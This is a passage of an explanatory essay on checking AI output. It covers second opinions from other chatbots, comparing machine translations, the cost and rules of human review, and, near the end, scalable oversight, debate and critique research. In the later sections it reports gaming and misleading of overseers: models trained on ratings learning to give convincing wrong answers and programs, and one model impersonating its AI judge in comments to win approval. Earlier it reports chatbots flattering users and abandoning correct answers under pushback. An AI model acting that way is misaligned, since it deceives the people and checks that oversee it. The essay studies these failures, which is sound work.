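The researchers compared people with each other and, separately, compared each person's answers across their six questions. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. If the other AI's answers were correcting people's mistakes, people should have done better on those questions. People who habitually consult several AI tools may simply be more careful, or better at judging answers. People may also have turned to another AI when a question was hard, which would hide a real benefit.

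Use of other AI sources predicted accuracy when the chatbot's answer was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. If the effect is real, consulting another AI may mostly have led people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Lu and colleagues found the reverse, in that second opinions mainly helped people avoid wrong answers and made them less likely to accept right ones. The difference would make sense if the other AI tools usually confirmed the chatbot's right answers and sometimes repeated its wrong ones. This is a guess, because the extension recorded which pages people opened but not their contents.

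The result for web search may not apply to ordinary questions either. The researchers chose questions on which conflicting online sources confuse chatbots, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Many people who searched would therefore have found pages that agreed with the mistake. Participants most often mentioned agreement between sources when asked how they had decided what to trust.

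### A friendly tone

Half the participants in this experiment used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Only seven of the 199 mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided.

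A chatbot's warmth may make people agree with it more whether its answer is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues treat this effect as a specific danger with wrong answers, but it was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though there it fell just short of significance. Warmth also did not significantly lower people's accuracy. Even so, someone comparing two tools should be wary of preferring the friendlier one, since its tone doesn't indicate which answer is right.

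### Ten answers from one model

People can also get a second opinion by asking the same model again. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed each of 19 current and former graduate students a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, ten answers to the same question side by side. The researchers hoped the variation would keep people from trusting the model too much. With so few participants, they found no statistically significant effects.

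In interviews, both agreement and variety among the ten answers could raise a participant's opinion of the model. Some took consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said the similar answers made the model seem "pretty reliable". Another thought that answers containing different facts showed how knowledgeable the model was, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

Counting answers is risky, as one set of ten answers to a puzzle about three unrelated women shows. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira. In two of those eight, the reasoning led to Clarissa, but the model did not correct the first sentence. A reader who counted opening sentences would have found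 an eight-to-two majority for Keira, while one who read the reasoning could have seen that something was wrong. Newer models rarely fail puzzles this simple, but the same problem can occur on any question where a model favours one wrong answer.

### Comparing two translations

These findings and what is known about shared errors between models suggest a way to use a second AI on a text you cannot read. In an invented example, a Spanish-speaking landlord sends a tenant in the United States a letter saying that the rent will rise to $950 starting "5/6", that rent "se paga por mes vencido", and that the tenant must give 30 days' written notice before leaving.

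The tenant pastes the Spanish into two translation tools, each in a new conversation, and asks for a full English version. The tenant does not show either tool the other's translation or ask whether a translation is correct. The tenant then ignores differences in style and compares only the points where a mistake would cost money or cause trouble: amounts, dates, and who has to do what by when.

| What the tenant needs to know | First tool | Second tool | What to do |
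|---|---|---|---|
| The new rent | $950 | $950 | Accept it as probably right |
| When it starts | 5/6 | 5/6 | Nothing seems to need checking, but the tenant reads May 6 and the landlord meant June 5 |
| When rent is due | "for the overdue month" | "at the end of each month" | Ask someone |
| Notice before leaving | 30 days, in writing | 30 days | Ask whether it must be in writing |

The phrase about the month means that the tenant pays each month's rent at the end of that month, so the second tool is right, but the tenant has no way to know that. The second version reads more naturally, but natural phrasing is the kind of cue that misled the museum visitors in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

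Telling one tool that the other translated the text differently is not a reliable way to find out which version is right. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A tool that changes its translation when challenged may therefore be responding to the pushback rather than correcting an error. If it doesn't change its translation, the tenant still has the same two versions.

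Comparing two translations this way cannot catch the mistake in the date. Both tools copied the date unchanged, so the English versions match, but in Spanish the day comes before the month. The tenant, reading the month first, would raise the payment a month early.

How much the comparison helps depends almost entirely on how people handle the disagreements. Suppose each tool gets 50 of 1,000 such points wrong. Both are wrong on 15 points, about the overlap that Gorbett and colleagues' measurements would suggest, and they make the same mistake on 10 of those. The two versions then match on 925 points and differ on 75.

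| What the user does | Points still wrong, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Relies on one tool | 50 |
| Compares both and guesses when they differ | 50 |
| Compares both and has a bilingual person settle the 75 differences | 10 |

Guessing which tool is right does not reduce the number of errors, because it corrects some of the first tool's errors but lets in just as many from the second. This may partly explain why second opinions did not make Lu's participants more accurate, since people who cannot tell which opinion is right are close to guessing. If a bilingual person settles the differences, four fifths of the errors disappear, and that person has to check only 7.5% of the points. The 10 errors that remain are those where both tools made the same mistake.

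For instructions in Chinese, the doctor could start a new conversation with each tool, have it translate the other's Chinese back into English, and compare the results with the original on the same few points. Neither tool would then be checking its own work, but the usual limits of back-translation would still apply.

The steps do not all have equally good support.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
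| Ask each tool afresh, without showing it the other's answer | Evidence about models: they overrate answers that share their own mistakes, and they can give way when challenged. That this helps users is an inference. |
| Have each tool produce its own version | Evidence from mathematics and programming, where independent answers expose errors. For translation it is an inference, and Metzger's results with Buddhist scripture are a reason for caution. |
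| Compare only the points that matter | Partly evidence: matching numbers and units caught every planted change to them in Oksanen's manuals, and question tables helped Ki's participants. Both compared a text with its translation, so applying this to two translations is an inference. |
| Take disagreements to someone who can settle them | Logic: if two versions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The film-review experiments also show that people handle such conflicts badly alone. How much is gained depends on the person asked. |
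| Do not treat agreement as proof | Direct evidence from many measurements of errors that models share. |

The procedure also depends on people using it when nothing looks wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the people who trusted chatbots most were the least likely to open another source and the most likely to accept a wrong answer. A rule set in advance, such as comparing every document that involves money, medicine or a deadline, would not depend on the user having doubts.

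## Review by a qualified person, and the rules that require it

A doctor who cannot read Chinese can ask a professional translator to check the discharge instructions, and the tenant can ask a bilingual friend about the phrase the two tools disagreed on. Someone with the right knowledge can catch errors that users, lookup tools and second AI models all miss. But experts also miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and their review usually costs more than other checks.

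### When review is worth its cost

Suppose *e* is the chance that an output contains a harmful error, *H* is the harm the error would do, and *C* is the cost of having someone review the output. Review is worth paying for when

$$e \times H > C$$

In the table, the 2% comes from the 2019 test of Google Translate on Spanish discharge instructions. The other figures are invented.

| | Dinner invitation to a neighbour | Instruction about a medicine |
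|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error | 5% | 2% |
| Harm if it happens | $10 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm | $0.50 | $400 |
| Cost of review | $20 | $40 |
| Decision | Send it | Have a translator review it |

The invitation is more likely to contain an error, but the worst likely result is a neighbour who turns up on the wrong evening.

This rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer with a miss rate of *m* prevents only part of the harm, so the condition becomes

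$$e\,(1-m)\,H > C$$

A translator who misses 20% of harmful errors prevents $320 of expected harm for a $40 fee. One who rushes and misses 95% prevents only $20, so the review is worth less than the fee. The comparison should also count delays and the correct translations that the reviewer sends back by mistake. In an emergency, an hour's wait for a translator may do more harm than a bad translation.

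With the more careful translator, review is worthwhile if more than one in 400 instructions contain a harmful error. A hospital that knew its tool made harmful errors less often than that could reasonably stop reviewing every instruction.

The organisation that decides whether to pay for review often bears little of the harm. Here the hospital pays the $40, but the patient bears most of the $20,000 in harm. If the hospital expected to bear less than an eighth of the harm, through lawsuits or further treatment, it would save money by skipping the review. This is one argument for requiring review by law.

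### What a clean sample proves

A hospital can estimate its tool's error rate by having a translator check a random sample of sentences. If the translator finds no errors, the rate may still be above zero. Setting $(1-e)^n$, the chance that *n* random sentences are all correct, to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

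The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *e* is close to −*e* when *e* is small.

| Correct sentences in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

A tool that gets one sentence in 20 wrong would still produce a sample of 60 clean sentences about 5% of the time. To show that its tool's error rate was below the 0.25% threshold, the hospital would need about 1,200 clean sentences, or 1,500 if the translator overlooks a fifth of the errors. The result applies only to the language, type of text and version of the tool that the hospital sampled.

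Random samples often miss rare, serious errors. Suppose a hospital translates leaflets with 2,000 sentences, of which 40 give doses or warnings, and four of those 40 are dangerously wrong. A random sample of 60 sentences has an 89% chance of missing all four. The hospital could then correctly report an error rate below 5%, since only 0.2% of the sentences are wrong, but patients could still take the wrong dose.

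The hospital would do better to have the translator read all 40 critical sentences and a random 20 of the rest. This takes the same amount of work, and a translator who misses a fifth of errors would find about three of the four. But finding no errors in the 20 sentences would only show that the error rate in the remaining text is below about 15%. If there are too many critical sentences to read them all, the hospital can draw a separate random sample from them, but the translator would have to find no errors in 300 sentences to show that the error rate in that group is below 1%.

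Staff who don't know the other language can still pick out the critical sentences by marking them in the English before translation. They would look for doses, dates, warning signs, and words such as "stop" and "not". They could also use a model's risk scores, like those Metzger tested on Buddhist scripture, to find passages they overlooked.

### How reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who start from an AI's draft may anchor on it, letting it shape how they read the original. A translator who reads the English kidney instruction first would probably take "hold" to mean "stop taking", but after reading a Chinese draft that tells the patient to keep taking the medicine, the same translator might read "hold" as "keep" and see no conflict. The risk may be greater if developers trained the system on reviewers' approval, because it may have learned to produce drafts that look right to reviewers.

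One remedy is for reviewers to write down the original's instructions to the patient before opening the draft. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams answered before seeing the AI's answer, and it seldom misled them. They were not translators, so this result only suggests that the remedy would help.

Even a well-qualified reviewer can miss errors when rushed. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Noor Hindi, *Green*, 2025). Better AI could add to the time pressure. If only one sentence in 50 is wrong, the reviewer will make few corrections, and an employer who sees this may decide that the review needs less time.

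In an asylum appeal in October 2026, an obvious error got past several people before the judge noticed it. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a witness letter that ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format". The witness told the judge that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The appellant's solicitors then filed the letter with the offer still in it. The daughter may have focused on whether the translation preserved her father's words and paid less attention to words he never wrote. The solicitors could have seen the problem without knowing Arabic. Nobody argued at the hearing that the use of AI made the letter less reliable as evidence.

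A reviewer's credentials may also not match the task. The physicians in the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues did not know Chinese, and a bilingual relative may not know the medical terms. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports the US health department's warning that someone who speaks both languages "may not be qualified as an interpreter". Checking a translated consent form requires knowledge of both languages and of the procedure, and sometimes no single person has all of it.

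### Judging the reviewer

Someone who cannot judge a translation cannot directly judge a translator's corrections either. A certificate can be evidence of the translator's competence, but Levy's objection to Goldman applies here too, since the user has to know which certificates to trust.

A user can partly solve this problem by testing the reviewer. A hospital could pay one translator to plant 20 errors in a set of correct translations and ask another to review them. Even without knowing the language, the hospital can count how many of the planted errors the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 16, the estimated miss rate is 20%. With only 20 errors, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

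Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without planted errors. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If that is also the share of all errors that the second reviewer catches, then the 15 are 60% of the total, which must be about 25:

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

Together the two reviewers found 23 different errors, so about two remain, assuming that their misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, more than two remain, just as two AI models with correlated errors can agree on a wrong answer. The reviewers must also agree on what counts as an error. If trained people often disagree about this, as they did over pupils' mistakes in the study by Cohn and colleagues, neither reviewer's list would be a reliable standard.

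These measurements still require the user to trust whoever planted the errors or settled the disagreements, but they provide an estimate of *m*, the miss rate, which a certificate alone does not.

### What specialists found in asylum summaries

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for officials who decide the claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against the tool, but many of the report's figures come from the government.

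When the Home Office piloted an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews, specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy, according to a written parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. They removed 9% of the summaries for being inaccurate or leaving out information. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. From April to July, its specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries, according to Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 203 summaries were checked and 45 (22%) failed.

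If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate across all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have used different standards. If the 203 were 0.3% of the tool's output in those months, it produced roughly 68,000 summaries, and about 15,000 of them would have failed the same check. The sample was large enough to reveal the problem, but the specialists could correct only the summaries they checked.

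These figures include only the faulty summaries that the specialists caught. Experts can miss many AI errors when they are not looking for them, as happened with the invented references in scientific papers and the invented cases in lawyers' filings.

A caseworker can still compare a summary with the interview transcript, but reading the whole transcript takes up the time the summary was meant to save. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to check only the summaries that look wrong. A summary with an omission rarely looks wrong, because it can read as a complete account even if it leaves out that the claimant was tortured.

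The claimant is best placed to notice mistakes in the summary, because they know what they told the interviewer. According to Illingworth, claimants may correct the transcript but do not see the summary. Open Rights Group says the Home Office does not tell them when it has used AI to summarise their case. Showing claimants the summary would let them check it against what they said, though many would need a translation they could trust.

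### When no qualified person reads the translation

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), from the blog The Professional Interpreter, collects cases from policing and other fields. In one, police arrested a man after a machine translated an innocent greeting as a threat. In another, a court excluded evidence because a machine had failed to convey a police officer's question. Such a failure matters most when police rely on a person's consent to a search, because someone who did not understand the question may not have agreed to anything. An interpreter writes the blog and chose the worst cases, so the collection does not show how common such errors are.

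In Britain, a mental health advocate relied on a Google translation to explain patients' legal rights, and learned only from an interpreter that the text was almost unintelligible. In 2024, Google Translate still turned "to section you", the British expression for detaining someone in a psychiatric hospital, into the Portuguese for "to dry you". Any Portuguese speaker would see the mistake, but a patient in distress might not be able to tell anyone, and the staff would have no other way to find out.

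### The US rule on machine translation

US law requires human review of some machine translations in health care. The rule is section 92.201 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money. If one of them uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

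- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

This rule resembles a verbal version of the decision rule. The first two conditions concern the harm an error could do, and the third concerns how likely an error is. A hospital could still send a machine-translated note about parking without review, but the instruction about the kidney medicine meets at least two of the conditions. The rule makes no exception for tools that have done well on a sample, so the hospital would have to get that instruction reviewed even if the tool had made no errors in 1,200 sentences.

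The regulation also limits who can interpret conversations. A hospital may rely on a patient's minor child only in an emergency, and only until it finds a qualified interpreter. It may rely on an unqualified adult in the same situation, or if the patient asks for that person in private with a qualified interpreter present. The witness's daughter in the asylum appeal would meet the US standard for reviewing a hospital's translation only if she were a qualified translator.

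The rule is less clear about apps that translate speech. Its review requirement covers machine translation, which Slator describes as text-based. Hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one for a conversation, but an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, notes that the framework for interpreters does not clearly include or exclude AI.

The review requirement, section 92.201, was still in the eCFR on July 20, 2026. The eCFR is a continuously updated online version of the code, but not an official legal edition. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The review requirement is in the same rule, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list it among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in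 force. The health department has separately stopped using disparate impact, a policy's unequal effect on different groups, to find discrimination under an older civil rights law, as KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Section 92.201 requires review directly, so nobody should need to prove unequal effects to show that a hospital broke it.

The rule does not limit the share of errors a reviewer may miss or set a minimum time for review. A hospital could technically comply by giving a qualified translator an hour to approve hundreds of sentences.

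### The EU rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of all AI systems that it classes as high-risk, rather than singling out translation. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

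*Article 26*, from the same European Commission site, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support. It does not define competence. An official who knows asylum law but not the claimant's language might be competent to override a recommendation, yet unable to tell whether the translation behind it was right.

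For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, article 14 also forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. Two people help more if neither sees the other's answer first, for the same reason that a user should ask two AI models separately.

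None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products under other EU safety laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives August 2, 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also weakens a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and must now take measures to support that understanding.

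Making people aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in a system's design and the context in which people use it. For example, a provider can warn caseworkers about over-reliance, but their employer decides how many cases they must finish each day. General warnings also had little effect in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't enable a doctor who can't read Chinese to check the Chinese text.

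### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they share two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. This gives officials and the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

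Adding a reviewer could leave people worse off. Suppose trained staff make serious errors in 4% of the summaries they write, while an AI tool makes them in 20%. An agency would probably reject the tool without review, but adopts it because a person will check each summary. If that person catches half of the errors, 10% of the final summaries are seriously wrong, more than twice the staff's rate. The reviewer would have to catch 80% of the errors to match that rate.

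The debate over the asylum tool fits part of this argument. A member of parliament asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), began by answering that the department had designed the tool with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind and that officials could not use it to decide a claim. That addresses who makes the decision, but an official can still make the wrong decision if the summary omits a fact.

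One reply to Green is that some kinds of oversight are much easier than others. An official who reviews a prediction, such as whether someone will commit a crime, cannot look up the answer. A translator can check a translation against the original text, and the specialists in the asylum pilot could check the summaries against the transcript. They found enough faults to remove 9% of the summaries, so people can do this work when they have the knowledge, the source and the time. This limits Green's first claim more than the second, because the Home Office later used the tool nationally with almost none of that specialist review.

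Articles 14 and 26 of the EU rules require more than a person's presence: overseers must have competence, authority and a system they can understand. These conditions are sensible, but an organisation can meet them without finding out how many errors its overseers miss.

Agencies should still keep human review. If a hospital is going to use machine translation anyway, a translator who catches half of the dangerous errors protects patients better than no translator. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, allows for human review. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the agency's case before it adopted the tool. For translations and summaries, an agency could gather that evidence by planting known errors and publishing the share that reviewers miss under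 a normal day's workload and time limits.

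## Overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers

A hospital can usually find someone who reads both English and Chinese. AI developers often have more trouble finding qualified people to rate their models' answers. They need ratings for thousands of answers, and few people can tell a right answer from a wrong one on a hard question in chemistry or law. A rater without that knowledge can judge the answer no better than the doctor could judge the Chinese instructions.

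But the rater's judgment also changes the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. The translation app that turned "hold" into "keep taking" misread an ambiguous word, and would have done so whether or not the doctor could notice. Training on ratings, by contrast, rewards every answer that raters approve, including wrong ones, so the errors they miss become more common than the errors they catch.

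### How training can wear out a check

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions, 100 of which it cannot answer correctly however long the training lasts. At first, 90 of its 100 wrong answers are clumsy and 10 are convincing. Raters approve 80% of right answers, 20% of clumsy wrong ones and 80% of convincing wrong ones. If each round of training makes an answer more common in proportion to how often raters approve it, the ratio of convincing to clumsy errors grows fourfold each time. After *n* rounds, the share *s* of wrong answers that are convincing is given by

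$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{10}{90}\times 4^n$$

| Rounds of training | Wrong answers that are convincing | Wrong answers that raters approve | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 9.2% |

The model is wrong on the same 100 questions throughout, and the raters judge each kind of answer as well as they did before, but their miss rate has nearly tripled. Their check used to lower the risk of error from 10% to 3.5%, and now lowers it only to 9.2%. Total approvals have also risen from 746 to 793, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think the model had improved.

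Training on ratings helps with questions the model can answer, because raters approve right answers more often than clumsy wrong ones. Training can therefore make a model more accurate overall while making its remaining errors harder to catch. It also makes old measurements of a reviewer unreliable. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors in last year's model may catch a much smaller share in this year's if training has removed the kind of error the reviewer was good at spotting.

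### What training on approval did

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that measured this effect on people. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers after training.

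| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier human judgements of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent about as long on each answer as before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence. It also contradicted itself less often, and contradictions were one of the few cues that helped people without subject knowledge in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

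Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the passage experiments, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. The model that gave the rewards did not see the story at all. Like the model with 100 unanswerable questions in the example above, the trained model in most cases could not have known the answer and could earn reward only by sounding right.

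When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a model that could read them, accuracy rose along with the reward. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluation. In their reply, the original researchers defended the missing story as realistic, since human raters seldom have time to check a long document. That is true of many raters, but the passage results still show only what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to find the answer. They provide little evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is less affected, though the experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

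A newer experiment, which used an AI judge instead of people, gives better evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

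The model's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising approval and not known when to stop training.

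### Training on agreement

A developer with no reliable judge could reward a model for agreeing with itself. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this on questions about charts in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. They drew each chart in eight styles and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, the same question about each version. They then trained the model to give its most common answer.

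Suppose the model reads the same wrong value from four of the eight drawings, the right value from two and other values from the last two. Training then makes it give that wrong value for all eight, so agreement rises from 50% to 100%.

In all five training runs, the accuracy of the model's most common answer fell, by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on two other types. Agreement among the model's answers also became a worse guide to which were right on the trained types, but a slightly better one on the other two, even though the model agreed with itself more and was right less often there. The experiment used one older model and artificial charts, and a similar method had improved accuracy on natural images in earlier work. Agreement can be a useful check on a model's answers, but it may stop being useful once the model has been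 trained to agree with itself.

### Non-experts working with a model

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. To test such a method, researchers need tasks whose answers somebody knows. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", in which non-experts use a model to try to match the judgement of experts. Samuel Bowman and others ran early sandwiching experiments on question answering in 2022.

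A larger recent test gives little reason to think that a model's help is enough. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions with known answers, covering specialist knowledge, factual searches, long passages and the detection of deception. On the main test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three to five people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. Using people's answers where the model was unsure and they were confident raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was too small to confirm this gain.

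People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have been correct only about 78% of the time. The model's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions made up that 8.9%.

The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants tended to favour the first answer shown, even when the second was correct. People became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model, which is of little use to an overseer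 whose job is to catch its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into about nine smaller tasks and answer them all. People took over the tasks it was unsure about, and the model combined the results.

| Type of question | Change in people's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Long passages | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Factual searches | +10 |
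| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

Each figure rests on few questions, since there were only 191 low-confidence questions in total. The participants were also laypeople, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions. Still, the failure on deception has a clear cause. Given a conversation in which an AI might have been deceiving someone while discussing gardening, the model produced smaller tasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the AI was being deceptive.

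### Critiques written by models

A model can point out flaws in an answer instead of suggesting one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews research from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 research also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise, so it's unclear whether critics will keep up.

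Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model wrote and defended an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with a version in which a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and why before the weaker model decided. The critic did not have to argue against a correct answer.

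With three of the pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further argument changed very few verdicts.

The critic made no difference with the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judge also checked less when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the smaller of two OpenAI open models had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. People do something similar when they take a chatbot's list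 of sources as proof that someone has checked the answer.

A useful critique gives the judge something to test. Even a judge who could never have written a program can run it to confirm the critique "This program fails when the list is empty," but "This program is badly designed" does not help a weak judge. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the critic's advantage from other differences between the models, and they tested only tasks with a definite right answer.

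### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

An accounting example shows how this could let a judge settle a question that is too large to check. One model gives the total of 1,024 invoices, and another says the total is wrong. The first must then state the total for each half of the pile, and the second picks the half it disputes. After ten such steps, only one invoice is left:

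$$1{,}024 \div 2^{10} = 1$$

The judge checks ten small additions and reads one invoice. If the original total was false, an honest opponent can always narrow the dispute to a mistake. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general theorem that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time is roughly what a computer can do efficiently, and PSPACE probably includes much harder problems.

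The judge must be able to settle the last step of the debate. Two models arguing over the kidney instruction might narrow their dispute to one Chinese verb, which the doctor could look up in a dictionary. If they disagreed over whether the wording would confuse an elderly patient, the doctor would have no such reference to settle it.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. A 2022 study found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, so part of the benefit came from the evidence the debaters revealed. Another 2024 study found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything.

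Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model, the adviser, argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in the judge's position when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer, as most chatbot users do. When researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In an experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

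*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. The researchers asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In a debate, two copies of the model each wrote three messages of up to 100 words.

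| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with answers combined by a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

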